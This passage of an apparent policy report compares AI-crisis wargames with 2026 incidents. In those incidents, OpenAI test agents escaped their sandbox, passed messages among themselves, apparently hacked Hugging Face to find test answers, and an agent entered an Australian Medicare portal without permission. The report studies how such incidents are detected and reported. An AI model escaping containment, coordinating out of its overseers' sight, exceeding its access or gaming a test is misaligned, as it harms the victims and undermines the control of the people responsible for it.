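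RAND players also lose nothing if they are wrong, even if they order a needless shutdown of the power supply. In January 2022, by contrast, Zelensky had to weigh a possible invasion against panic in the markets.

The players are not always senior officials. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former members of the US government, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All the players in one run were current or former officials, but only one of the 12 in another was.

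The exercises are better evidence of what a committee would lack. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players argued over who had attacked and wanted the government to be able to trace such attacks quickly. Girven says the aim is to prepare rather than to predict.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. The tests ran in a closed environment, but some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

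| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI staff notice forbidden internet access around this date | −46 |
| 27 June | Security alert, but the test continues | −14 |
| 5 July | Second alert, and OpenAI shuts down a compromised service | −6 |
| 7 July | Tests resume | −4 |
| 11 July | Intrusion into Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 5 |
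| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 |

OpenAI therefore had at least three signals before the intrusion. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it. Strange behaviour in a hacking test may have seemed normal, much as the duty officer in Hawaii assumed the aircraft on the radar were American bombers.

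OpenAI did act quickly on the second alert, taking the compromised service offline and cancelling the agents' credentials within a day. But it restarted the tests two days later, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. The agents had also been leaving one another messages since May. Some staff had noticed, but the leaders responsible for dealing with incidents did not know how significant it was. These leaders fixed the weakness they had found without understanding how the agents were cooperating.

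Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. It stopped the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. It also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, where it found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some because of the attack. By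 then, each company had known part of the explanation for several days.

In Robot Insurgency, investigators traced the attack in about a week, but that timing was scripted. OpenAI took nine days, with the evidence on its own computers. A government would have needed OpenAI to hand that evidence over.

OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to find it. It began shutting down the test on 20 July and reported all work with that family of models stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

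OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to examine what the agents had done. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but none of the three earlier signals, so the reviewers were not asked to assess the delay that mattered most for preventing the attack. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

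### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' behaviour and found an earlier incident. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicine had entered parts of an Australian government website that it had no permission to use. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 24 September, Australian time (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

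TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August and notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 30 days later, on 10 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security, five days after that, on 15 September.

| Period | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
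| From the intrusion until OpenAI finds that its agents did it | 9 days | 54 days |
| Until OpenAI tells the victim | Same day | 30 days |
| Until the public learns who was responsible | 1 day | 14 days |
| Total | 10 days | 98 days |

OpenAI was responsible for the 84 days before the Australian government heard anything, and the government for the 14 days after that. The government took five of those 14 days, including a weekend, to pass the message from one agency to another. OpenAI had made this harder by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Officials were already investigating during the other nine days, which ended with Albanese's announcement.

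The division is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because for the first 54 days the Australian government could have noticed the intrusion on its own website. Albanese said the investigation would examine why it had not, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The next 30 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what its agent had done, but it could have sent the government a provisional warning with very little effort.

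The Hugging Face case probably moved faster because the victim had noticed the attack and announced it. In Australia, nobody was asking questions and the harm was slight. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A more damaging intrusion might have come to light sooner, unless it was carried out carefully.

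### Would emergency plans or reporting duties have helped?

The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. They thought the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. The officials in the European exercises also wanted an agreed threshold.

OpenAI might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had agreed in advance that staff must stop the test at any sign of agents reaching the internet without permission. Staff would then have stopped it by 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. Interrupting a test does little harm, so under the act-or-wait rule even weak evidence would have justified it. The plan would also have needed to set out what staff must learn before resuming, because OpenAI did interrupt its tests on 5 July but resumed them too soon. OpenAI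 has since said that it is centralising its response to incidents.

Governments would have gained more from requiring companies to report intrusions. If Australian law had required notice within three days of discovery, the government would have heard by 14 August, 27 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the intrusion. A named contact would have saved a few more days.

Such a reporting duty cannot shorten the time before a company knows what its agents have done. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that rarely checks its agents will seldom miss it. OpenAI found the Australian incident only because the much larger one in July had prompted it to look. A reporting duty would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep records of what they do.

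Australia has so far responded by reviewing its own procedures. In September the government set up a taskforce to decide whether they suit incidents involving AI, and began a forensic investigation with the Signals Directorate. The minister for government services also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count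 or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

There has been little visible progress since then. In a speech on 11 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were still creating the channel, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in China that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether the channel had opened by December.

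Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. An incident like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would give officials regular practice with the channel, but they might miss an important message among trivial ones.

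Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement, a warning could not move through the channel until a company chose to tell its government.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Players in Robot Insurgency who blamed China were ready to treat the attack as an act of war. They might have hesitated if Beijing had promptly told them it was an accident or denied any part in it, though they would have had to decide whether to believe the message. The players wanted a back channel to China set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the risk. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

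Unlike an accident, which a government has reason to report because it might otherwise look like an attack, a rapid push for AI capabilities is something a government would have strong reason to hide if it hoped to gain a decisive lead.
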